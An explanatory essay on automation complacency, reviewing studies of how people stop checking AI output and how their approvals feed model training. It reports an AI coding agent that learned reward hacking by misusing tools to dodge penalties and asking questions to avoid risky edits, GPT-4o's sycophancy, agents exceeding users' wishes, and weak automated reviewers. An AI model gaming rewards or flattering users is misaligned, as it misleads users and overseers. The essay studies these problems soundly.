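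Seeing an automated aid fail in one way doesn't necessarily make people more careful about everything it does. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 24 participants used a diagnostic aid with an alarm, and some of them experienced missed alarms during training. Those participants later relied less on the alarm, but they were no better at verifying the aid's diagnoses, and no less likely to follow a wrong one, than participants who had only been told that failures might occur. Similarly, a programmer whose AI assistant once wrote code that crashed might run the next function before accepting it but never check whether a date range includes its last day.

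### Recruiters who knew how good their AI was

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI, whereas the aid in the Berlin laboratory was equally reliable for everyone. His model implies that a very good algorithm can lead to worse joint results than a mediocre one, because people make less effort when the AI is better. To test this, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job.

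The recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three versions of it. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, the HBS AI Institute's summary of the experiment, gives the versions' accuracy as about 99%, 85% and 75%. Recruiters knew which version they had. Those with the 75% version spent more time on each application and were less inclined to pick the recommended candidate automatically. They also performed better than recruiters with the 85% version.

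Different recruiters used different versions, so this is an effect of reliability, not a decline over time. The recruiters knew the quality in advance, so the experiment shows how people act on a belief about an AI's accuracy, but not how they form it. Time spent and willingness to depart from the recommendation are indirect measures of v and provide little information about d.

If, for simplicity, each recommendation is either right or wrong, a recruiter who blindly follows the 85% version makes 15 mistakes in 100 cases. To match that with the 75% version, a recruiter must correct 10 of the AI's 25 mistakes and add none. This requires a vd of at least 0.4, so the less accurate AI can lead to better decisions only if its users can improve on its recommendations. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that automation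 below about 70–75% reliability can be worse than none. The recruiters' 75% version was close to that limit.

Reviewers who make the same number of false approvals can give a developer training labels with very different amounts of information about what the AI got wrong. In this simplified case, both recruiters let through 15 wrong recommendations in 100, but the one who corrects 10 mistakes produces labels with J = 0.4, while the one who accepts everything produces labels with J = 0.

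### Testers who approved dangerous commands

Anthropic's post on permission prompts in its coding agent reports the largest of the recent experiments. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt changed into a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Just 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

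The study counted blocked commands, so it measured vd. If the commands were as obviously dangerous as Anthropic describes, most testers who read one carefully should have recognized the danger, and the low figure would mainly reflect a low v. This is a guess, because Anthropic does not report who read the prompts.

The exact 13.6% figure deserves little weight outside the study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer at work. Knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. Anthropic was also making a case for its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and a poor human score helped that case. Still, the figure would have to be far higher to be evidence of careful review.

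The evidence for a decline is weaker than the evidence for a low average. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic does not report randomizing the timing of the switch. If it depended on how each session went, the late group may have contained more people who click through prompts quickly. For example, if careful testers catch 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch 5%, an early group that is 60% careful and 40% hasty would catch 17%, and a late group that is all hasty would catch 5%, even though nobody's behavior changed.

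Even with random timing, the cause of a decline in checking would be uncertain. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has more reason to trust the agent, but has also been working for longer. Gouraud and colleagues note that people get worse at picking out rare signals the longer they watch for them. An experimenter could distinguish growing trust from tiredness by keeping session length the same and varying how often the agent visibly goes wrong.

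Taken at face value, the figures suggest that most of the errors in such labels are there from the start. Testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands early on and 95% later, an increase of about a seventh. J was therefore at most 0.17 in the early sessions and at most 0.05 later. A developer who prevented the decline in checking would still collect approvals for about five out of six dangerous commands.

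The automated reviewer also blocked most of the commands that the testers blocked. The testers blocked 15% of the commands it blocked but only 6 of the 116 (5%) it let through, possibly because those 116 looked less alarming. If a block by either had been enough to stop a command, the share stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### Experts who knew the AI could be wrong

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which people had the time, the expertise and an instruction to check an AI's work. The researchers built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers told them to verify the judge's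 scores and not to copy them, but did not mention having altered some of those scores by two points or more.

The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors kept for analysis. They also disagreed with 10% of the judge's correct scores. The study shows a low catch rate, but it did not test for a decline or vary how reliable the judge was.

Because the experts had to give a verdict on every score, v should have been close to 1, and the results give rough estimates of 0.44 for d and 0.10 for g. An expert could still fill in the form without much thought, as some of the Berlin students effectively did. Bigger errors were easier to spot: the experts caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, the largest the scale allows. Some of the misses may be differences of opinion, since the experts agreed only moderately with each other before they saw the AI's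 output. The researchers tried to limit this by excluding planted errors where the experts had no clear consensus.

Lack of knowledge also limited which errors the experts caught. In a video on cell division, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. The AI judge identified the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation when they scored the video alone. One commented that they did not know enough to judge it, so more checking would not have helped that person.

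The earlier worked example, with an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time, used a detection rate of d = 0.8. With d = 0.44, users who check 80% of outputs falsely approve 6.5% of all outputs rather than 3.6%. If they then check only 10%, false approvals rise to 9.6%, an increase of about half. With d = 0.8, the same drop in checking raised false approvals to about two and a half times their earlier level. People who are bad at spotting errors produce worse labels at both checking rates, but the quality of their labels falls less when they check less.

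The experts' stated agreement with the AI separated right scores from wrong ones fairly well, but their edits hardly did. They disagreed with the AI 34 percentage points more often when its score was a planted error than when it was right. They revised their own scores in 21% of cases with a planted error and in 17% of cases where the AI was right. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognize a problem without acting on it. A simpler explanation for some of these cases is that an expert who thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to change their own score. Either way, a product that learned only from the edits would have missed most of what the experts knew.

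### Distrust after a visible error

Some research seems to point the other way. Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term algorithm aversion in 2015, after finding that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster who made more. Zhang and colleagues review similar findings that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect automated aid is, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless and so give each error too much weight. In one experiment they describe, researchers told people that an aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, when its actual accuracy was 75% for everyone. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated its accuracy.

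The Berlin students' drop in trust after a single failure fits this pattern. Their distrust was useful because it led them to check more. Distrustful users can instead reject outputs without reading them or stop using the assistant.

These responses affect the labels differently. More checking raises J. Rejecting outputs unread produces false rejections and adds no information, because it applies to right and wrong outputs alike. Users who leave produce no more labels, and those who stay probably include a larger share who never noticed a serious error. A developer could then see approval rates rise because the most critical users had left.

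Zhang and colleagues cite a study that found no evidence that people were better at identifying an aid's failures if they adjusted their trust as its reliability changed. In their own experiment, 36 students sorted shapes into two categories with the help of aids that were right 82% or 50% of the time. Reliability affected performance less when a follow-up experiment mixed aids of different reliability at random. General-purpose assistants present a similar difficulty, because the same program may handle one request very well and the next poorly, and the user may not be able to tell which.

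### Having to answer for the result

Kunz and Le conclude that people who knowingly skip checking AI-written content do so mainly because they aren't held accountable for monitoring it, rather than because they are overconfident in AI or lack skill. They ran six experiments with more than 1,300 participants, including 160 service workers. People who expected nobody to review their work were more likely to accept the AI's output unchecked, especially when the work was demanding and they had several things to do at once. People were also less willing to check when their tasks depended on their colleagues' work, probably because they assumed someone else would catch the errors.

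This is evidence about v, not about a decline over time or the AI's reliability. It agrees with the cost-benefit models described earlier, since accountability makes the consequences of missing an error worse for the person checking. But accountability doesn't make people better able to recognize an error, so it would do little to help the expert who did not know when DNA replicates.

Accountability can't be the whole explanation, because people's beliefs about the machine also matter. The Berlin students faced the same accountability whether or not the aid had failed early on, yet the early failure cut their mistakes by more than three-quarters.

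Kunz and Le also find that holding people responsible for results helps more than holding them responsible for following the right steps, because people who follow a procedure can mistake it for a thorough check. The Berlin students who opened every essential reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis would have passed an audit of the steps they followed.

### When complacency should win

Complacency and algorithm aversion are compatible because users react only to the errors they notice. If an assistant is wrong with probability e, a user who relies on their own checks notices about one error per 1 ÷ (evd) outputs, where vd is the probability that they check a wrong output and catch the error.

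With e = 10% and both v and d at 0.8, the user notices about one error in every 16 outputs. The Berlin students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. If that figure held more widely, this user would notice a new error before recovering from the last one, and should mostly distrust the assistant. If the assistant improves until it is wrong 1% of the time, the same user notices about one error in every 156 outputs and trusts it again for most of the time between errors. The figure of 20 comes from one laboratory task and could be very different for a chatbot, but better assistants should still move users from aversion toward complacency.

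A low v has the same effect even if the assistant doesn't improve, as in the loop described earlier. With e = 10% and v = 0.1, a user notices an error once in 125 outputs. Two colleagues could use the same tool for a month and form opposite opinions of it because only one of them happened to check carefully in the first week.

Obvious errors, such as code that crashes, should keep users wary even if they read little of the output. Zhang and colleagues note that failures on easy tasks damage trust more than failures on hard ones, because people notice them more readily. If an assistant stopped making silly mistakes before it stopped making subtle ones, its users would therefore no longer see the errors that had kept them alert. The missed-alarm experiment suggests that this alertness may not extend to subtle errors anyway, since participants became careful only about the kind of failure they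 had seen.

Accountability should outweigh complacency when people eventually discover errors and can trace them to the person who approved the work. This is much more likely with a crash than with a sales total that is slightly too low every month.

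## Records from deployed AI products

The laboratory sessions lasted a few hours at most, and few participants faced consequences from the results. People use coding agents on their own projects for months, and the companies that run these products record much of this use. The records can show how approval habits change over a longer time, but they rarely include the right answer. For example, a log records that a programmer accepted the sales function, but not that the function left out a day. Some of these companies have also explained how they train models on user signals, which is relevant to the third claim in the chain, that false approvals enter the training data.

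### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asked for permission before each action, but users could turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Anthropic thinks the gradual increase suggests that trust builds steadily.

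More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until the agent stops.

The rise in auto-approval looks like an example of the first claim, that people stop checking an agent that keeps being right. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that experienced users stop checking each step and watch the work as a whole. With auto-approval, users have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action, rather than refusing it when a prompt appears.

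That switch could account for the whole rise in interruptions only if people interrupted the two kinds of session at rather extremely different rates. Auto-approval goes from 20% to 40% of sessions as interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns. If all sessions had the same number of turns and neither rate changed with experience, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the rest. More likely, something else changes too. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

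An interruption doesn't always mean the user found a mistake, either. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If the mix is the same at every level of experience, new users step in with context or corrections in about 1.6% of turns and experienced users in about 2.9%. The study did not measure how often the agent was wrong, so it is unclear whether 2.9% is a lot.

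The rise in auto-approval may also partly reflect which users reach 750 sessions. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached that number before the study came out in February had averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from their first week. Some of the rise may also come from people discovering a setting that was off when they started.

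The two explanations have different consequences for training labels. A programmer's acceptance of a function is a good label if they read the finished code closely, even if they checked none of the agent's steps, but a poor one if they read neither the steps nor the code. Telling the explanations apart would require knowing what share of the agent's mistakes each group had caught by the end of a session.

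Data on Anthropic's own staff show that people can intervene less while an agent's work improves. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, by Claude's own classification, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The simpler explanation is that the staff had less to correct, though they may instead have become less careful.

In software that Anthropic's customers build on its models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The gap is understandable, because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. But if complex tasks also produce more mistakes, people are giving the least supervision to the tasks where mistakes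 are most common, and this uneven checking can make approvals rank outputs in the wrong order.

### Reading a 97% approval rate

In August 2026, Anthropic took the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users click through without reading. The rate alone can't establish this, because whether it is too high depends on how many of the commands were bad. Suppose 3% are bad, and users read every prompt and refuse only the bad commands. They approve 97%. Now suppose 20% are bad, and users read only 15% of the prompts, refuse every bad command they read, and approve everything else. They also approve 97%. Users catch every bad command in the first case (J = 1) but only 15% of them in the second (J = 0.15).

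Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%. Anthropic does not say whether it calculated the two figures in the same way, but if they are comparable, the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. Standing permission rules should have raised that share, because they remove routine commands from the prompts and leave the more doubtful ones. So either users were checking less or the agent was proposing fewer bad commands. Both are plausible, the second because newer models had come out in the meantime.

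Records are more informative when someone has separately established that an action was harmful, as in the study of 1,053 testers who saw planted commands. Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in which an automated reviewer made the decisions.

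This suggests that real users let damaging actions through, though a standing rule may have allowed some of those actions without asking the user. The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode. Those with the riskiest work may have kept manual approval because of the risk.

The 39% rejection rate for plans needs the same caution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people make about 70% of decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of decisions about how to do it. They therefore tend to have their own opinion of a plan. A user who wants a weekly report may reject a good plan for a daily one. A developer who recorded that as the agent's mistake would add a false rejection to the data.

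The 39% does show that approving everything isn't a universal habit. People readily object when they have a view on the question, whereas permission prompts are mostly about whether an action is safe.

The analysis of 400,000 sessions also included user approval in its measure of success. It counted a session as a verified success if a classifier judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests, committed code or the user saying so. Among sessions that produced code, managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests this may be partly because managers are more likely to say when they have got what they asked for.

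### Approvals that no person gave

Many Claude Code users had stopped answering some permission prompts well before the default changed. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let certain shell commands run without asking. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

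This is clear evidence that people stop reviewing individual actions, but not that they are foolish to do so. A programmer who can undo any change in seconds may lose very little by skipping the prompts. A single rule can cover thousands of commands that nobody looked at, and v is zero for all of them. If the agent's developer logs each one as approved, the log contains thousands of approvals that come from one decision, which the user may have made months earlier.

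On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In late October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. The reviewer, a classifier built on a language model, allows or blocks actions that a person would otherwise have to judge. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own agent, has a similar reviewer. It blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and only about 7% of chats that use it include any interruption for the user.

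Fewer of the approvals in these logs therefore come from people. The prompts that still reach a person are no longer a typical sample, because many come up after the reviewer has objected several times. Users might refuse a much larger share of them than before without having become more careful. Comparing approval rates from before and after August 2026 requires separating people's decisions from the reviewer's.

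The reviewer was itself a Claude model, so its decisions should not be treated as human ones. When Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the reviewer let through 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. If the reviewer misreads some requests in the same way as the agent, it will wrongly approve the agent's actions on those requests, which produces model-correlated label noise.

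The reviewer also skips edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can inspect those later and undo them. Claude Code used to ask by default before it modified a file, and the user's answer to that prompt came closer to a judgment of the code itself than answers to most other prompts. In the new mode, the agent can write the faulty sales function without the user or the reviewer approving the edit. A developer who wants to know whether the function was any good has to rely on what the user does afterwards.

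### OpenAI and the thumbs-up

The best-known case of a company training on approvals is an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

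OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards already used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not publish the formula or the weight it gave to the ratings. It had released five major updates to the model in about a year, so any effect of the ratings could reach users only every couple of months.

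OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from thumbs-up feedback.

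Approvals also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal it used to train the model, so the trial was bound to miss a fault that users enjoy.

The case shows that optimizing for approval can do harm, at least in combination with other changes, but not that declining checks were the cause. A person can read a flattering reply carefully and still press the thumbs-up. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, not inattentive users. To implicate declining checks, OpenAI would have had to show that users became worse at rating right answers above wrong ones as they got used to ChatGPT. Neither post reports such a comparison.

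The result still resembles the earlier example of the careful and fluent styles, in which users approved fluent answers more often because they checked them less, whether or not the answers were more accurate. With GPT-4o, users may simply have liked the agreeable answers more. Training on approvals favors whichever style users approve more often, so we can't tell from the outcome alone whether users checked the agreeable answers less or liked them more.

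### A controlled test at Meta

Han and colleagues isolated the effect of one approval signal much better. They trained three versions of Meta's chatbot identically except for the weight on the predicted Love reaction, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each round of training took one to two days. They then randomly assigned live users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

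Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. The average helpfulness score, which came from a separate reward model trained on expert judgments, fell from 1.53 to 1.46 and then to 1.28. The answers got worse, but it is hard to say by how much because the scale has no natural unit.

Training on heart reactions also made goodbyes more common in the model's replies. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often react at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the smaller weight and 2.8% with the larger. In some chats, the version with the larger weight produced goodbyes turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts produced about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

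Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in Love reactions. Yet Han and colleagues found that the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. A developer who tested only how well it predicted approval would have seen almost no sign of this problem.

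Han and colleagues also noticed that users gave hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct. A false answer can look just as correct to a user who doesn't check it, so false approvals can enter training this way. But the researchers did not count how many of the answers with hearts were wrong, or track whether that share grew as people used the chatbot for longer. Their experiment is good evidence that training on approvals can make a model less helpful, but it provides no evidence about whether users were checking less.

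### Thumbs-ups for false beliefs

Ratings of Claude are more relevant to errors that users don't notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for signs that the assistant had led someone to a false belief, or to a decision that did not reflect their own values.

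The share of positive ratings was above average in conversations where people appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average where they appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had written and then saying it "wasn't me". People in the second group often expressed regret. Sharma and colleagues infer that people can end up with distorted beliefs without knowing it. Users seem to withhold approval once they realize something has gone wrong, but a person with a new false belief usually doesn't realize it.

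This is what we would expect if users penalize only the errors they detect. It is weak evidence about v, because a person can examine an argument for a conspiracy theory at length and still be convinced. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate reply. Users who wanted to hear that they were right might have given it a thumbs-down.

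Bias in these ratings doesn't necessarily carry over to a trained model. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgment and sampled 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not change the share of bad answers much. The model therefore didn't discourage bad answers, but it also didn't show the strong preference for them that the raw ratings suggested.

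Changes in ratings over time are particularly hard to interpret. Problematic conversations became more common in the rated data over the year. Sharma and colleagues point out that as a model improves, fewer people complain about its basic failures, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the ratings. The approval rate can therefore change because different people are rating, or are rating for different reasons, even if everyone checks as much as before.

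### Learning from accepted code

Cursor trains on user signals much faster than OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Its autocomplete feature, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. The signal is whether the programmer accepts a suggestion. The reward favors acceptances and penalizes rejections, as in the earlier worked example, but Jackson and colleagues also account for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other places in the code. The method requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases versions frequently. In September 2025, the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

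The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests was the same, programmers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement seems to have come mostly from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. That makes the tool less distracting, but these figures don't show whether the accepted code was more correct.

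Cursor extended the approach to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, and described the results in March 2026. It turns users' responses to the agent's work into rewards, using a formula it does not publish, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a trial with live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new version was also about 10% faster, which might explain some of the fall in complaints.

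Jackson and colleagues describe two ways in which Composer learned to avoid a bad reward without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the agent used a tool incorrectly. The agent learned to misuse tools on tasks it was likely to fail, which meant it was not penalized for failing. Later it learned to respond with questions instead of making risky edits, because there was no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward.

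Cursor's engineers could catch the second problem without knowing which edits were correct, because the agent was making fewer and fewer edits. They can't detect false approvals this way, because false approvals look like an improvement in these records. Cursor also runs benchmark tests on each new version before release. These tests don't depend on users' attention, but they can catch only the kinds of mistake they cover.

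The speed of training matters too. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a programmer who finds the missing day on Friday may be correcting a function that Cursor has already counted as a success in several rounds of training. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will be judging a complete result. That may be true of users who check the result, but a complete result takes much more work to check than a single edit, and approval from a user who didn't check it because of its length would be no clearer than before.

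### Whose approvals companies may use

Companies' data terms show how widely they could use such signals. GitHub announced that from April 24, 2026, it would train models on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. The data can include outputs that users accept or modify, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) adds that it does not train on code stored in private repositories, but that the interaction data may come from someone working in one. For Anthropic, the rules for coding sessions are in Anthropic's *Data usage*, and those for feedback from business customers are in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

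| Source of the data | May the company train on it? |
|---|---|
| Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Copilot Business and Enterprise | No |
| Claude Code on Free, Pro and Max plans | Yes, if the user's training setting is on |
| Claude Code on commercial plans | Not by default, but it may use feedback that people send with the thumbs buttons |
| Claude Code's pop-up survey about how a session is going | No |

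A thumbs-up from an employee on a commercial plan may therefore end up in training, while a good rating in the pop-up survey can't, even though the two clicks feel the same to a user. When consumers allow training, Anthropic keeps their data and the feedback they submit for five years, so a careless approval could still be in use several model generations later.

GitHub reports that acceptance rates rose in several programming languages after it trained on interaction data from Microsoft employees. As with Tab, acceptance is both the measure of success and the kind of user action the company collects for training, so the new suggestions may have been more correct or only more plausible at a glance.

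Excluding business accounts may make the labels less reliable. Kunz and Le found that people check AI-written content more when they expect to answer for it, and a programmer at a company usually has colleagues who will see the code. If individual users have less reason to check, then under these terms GitHub collects data from the people whose approvals are least reliable. This is a guess, since someone working on their own project may care about it a lot, and neither company reports how often its users read what they accept.

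The terms also permit more than the companies may actually do. GitHub lists accepted outputs among the data it may use, but doesn't say whether it treats an acceptance as proof that the code was good. It might do that, or test the code first, or look only for tasks on which users often reject the assistant's work and have experts write better answers. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that Copilot was using a small statistical model to decide whether to show a suggestion, and that it hid any with a score below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance, but say that nobody outside the company knows what signal GitHub trained the model on.

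## Comparisons of approved labels with independent ones

Product records rarely show whether an approved output was right. To find out whether people's labels copy a model's mistakes, researchers need a second, independent label for each item, made by someone who saw neither the model's answer nor the user's approval of it.

In the usual study design, some annotators correct a model's suggested labels while others label the same items from scratch. Labels made with suggestions tend to be closer to the model's answers. This could be because annotators left the model's mistakes in, or because the suggestions helped them avoid their own. To tell which, someone has to compare the two versions without knowing where each came from, and not every study does this.

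These comparisons help test the second claim in the chain, that people approve wrong outputs. They are also the most direct evidence on whether the resulting label errors match the model's own.

### Correcting a program's grammar

Linguists have long built datasets by having a program analyze sentences and then correcting the result, which is faster than labeling by hand. Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, studied how this affects the labels. Two annotators marked the part of speech of every word in 50 English news sentences, first by hand and later by correcting a program's suggestions. The suggestions for half of the sentences came from a program that was right about 96% of the time, and the rest came from one that was right about 82% of the time. The table gives the percentage of words that each annotator labeled correctly.

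| Source of the suggestions | Annotator 1, by hand | Annotator 1, correcting | Annotator 2, by hand | Annotator 2, correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% program | 98.4 | 98.2 | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| 82% program | 98.1 | 95.8 | 94.6 | 95.2 |

The suggestions seem to have helped the less accurate annotator, though some of the gain may have come from practice, since the hand labeling came first. The more accurate annotator did worse with the weak program, making errors so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses in concentration. Both annotators said they had concentrated more without suggestions.

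The better program tended to mistake past participles for adjectives. Annotator 1 made this mistake four times when correcting the program's output for 25 sentences, and apparently never when labeling 50 sentences by hand. Annotator 2 also made it when labeling by hand, so the program doesn't explain Annotator 2's mistakes. A few words from two people are weak evidence, but Annotator 1's errors became more like the program's while their total number hardly changed.

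The two annotators also agreed with each other more when they used the better program's suggestions (0.983, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they labeled by hand (0.947). Two people who leave the same suggestion unchanged will agree whether or not it is right, so the higher agreement is ambiguous here, although developers often take agreement as a sign of good labels.

Even the answer key had this problem. It came from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of analyzed sentences whose makers had themselves corrected a program's tags. Fort and Sagot judged Annotator 1's hand labels better than the key on some sentences.

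### Two parsers and three answer keys

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, ran a larger and better-controlled version. They used two parsers, Turbo and RBG, programs that identify which word each word in a sentence depends on and how the two are related. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch, a second reviewed that analysis, a third reviewed Turbo's, and a fourth reviewed RBG's. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the analysis. They had to delete a mark on every line they approved, so they could not approve a line by doing nothing.

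Berzak and colleagues now had three answer keys for the same sentences. They scored both parsers against each key, counting a word as right if the parser got both its link and its relation type right.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's analysis, reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's analysis, reviewed | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's analysis, reviewed | 84.4% | 87.9% |

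The parsers score equally well on the first key, and each beats the other by three or four points on the key that began as its own output. Each also gains two or three points on the other's key, because their outputs share some patterns. Psychologists call this pull toward a starting value "anchoring".

The fifth student judged the disagreements between the keys without knowing their sources. The human-based and Turbo-based keys disagreed 444 times about which word another word depends on, and the judgments favored the human-based key in 64% of these cases. If those judgments were right, starting from Turbo's output made the labels of about 284 words worse and 160 better, a net loss of under 2% of the words in the sample. Turbo's score on these dependencies rose by 4.6 points, so the suggestions did modest damage to the labels but made the parser look much better than it was.

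The judges preferred the human-based version of a link more often when the parsers had disagreed. They chose it 78% or 79% of the time when a reviewer had approved an analysis that only one parser produced, and 58% of the time when both parsers had produced it. Some of the parsers' shared tendencies evidently led to reasonable alternatives, and an approved answer deserves more suspicion when a second program gives a different one.

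### Suggestions from language models

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) repeated the comparison with language models and 410 paid annotators. In the main task, annotators tagged 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines with themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labeled each quote, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

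Without suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had proposed. When annotators could see the proposals, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the researchers displayed them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not remove the effect. In one case, the suggestions changed the apparent findings about the community, because the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data went from 4 quotes to 19.

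The annotators don't seem to have been careless. They spent longer on each quote than people without suggestions, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often and felt more confident in their answers. So v was probably high, and the labels still moved toward the model. Less checking may make this worse, but people can copy a model's answers even when checking hasn't declined.

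Crowdworkers are easily influenced in this way, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge, but experts can be too. *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports that expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions for the topics of a transcript.

Both of these tasks involve judgment and may have no single right answer. GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that people had overlooked. The evidence that suggestions make labels worse is therefore stronger for the parsers, where blind judges compared the results, than for the language models.

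### How a model's score rises without the model improving

Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4 with the F1 score, which compares two sets of tags:

F1 = 2 × tags in both sets ÷ (model's tags + people's tags)

GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The corresponding averages for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, were 0.44 and 0.79.

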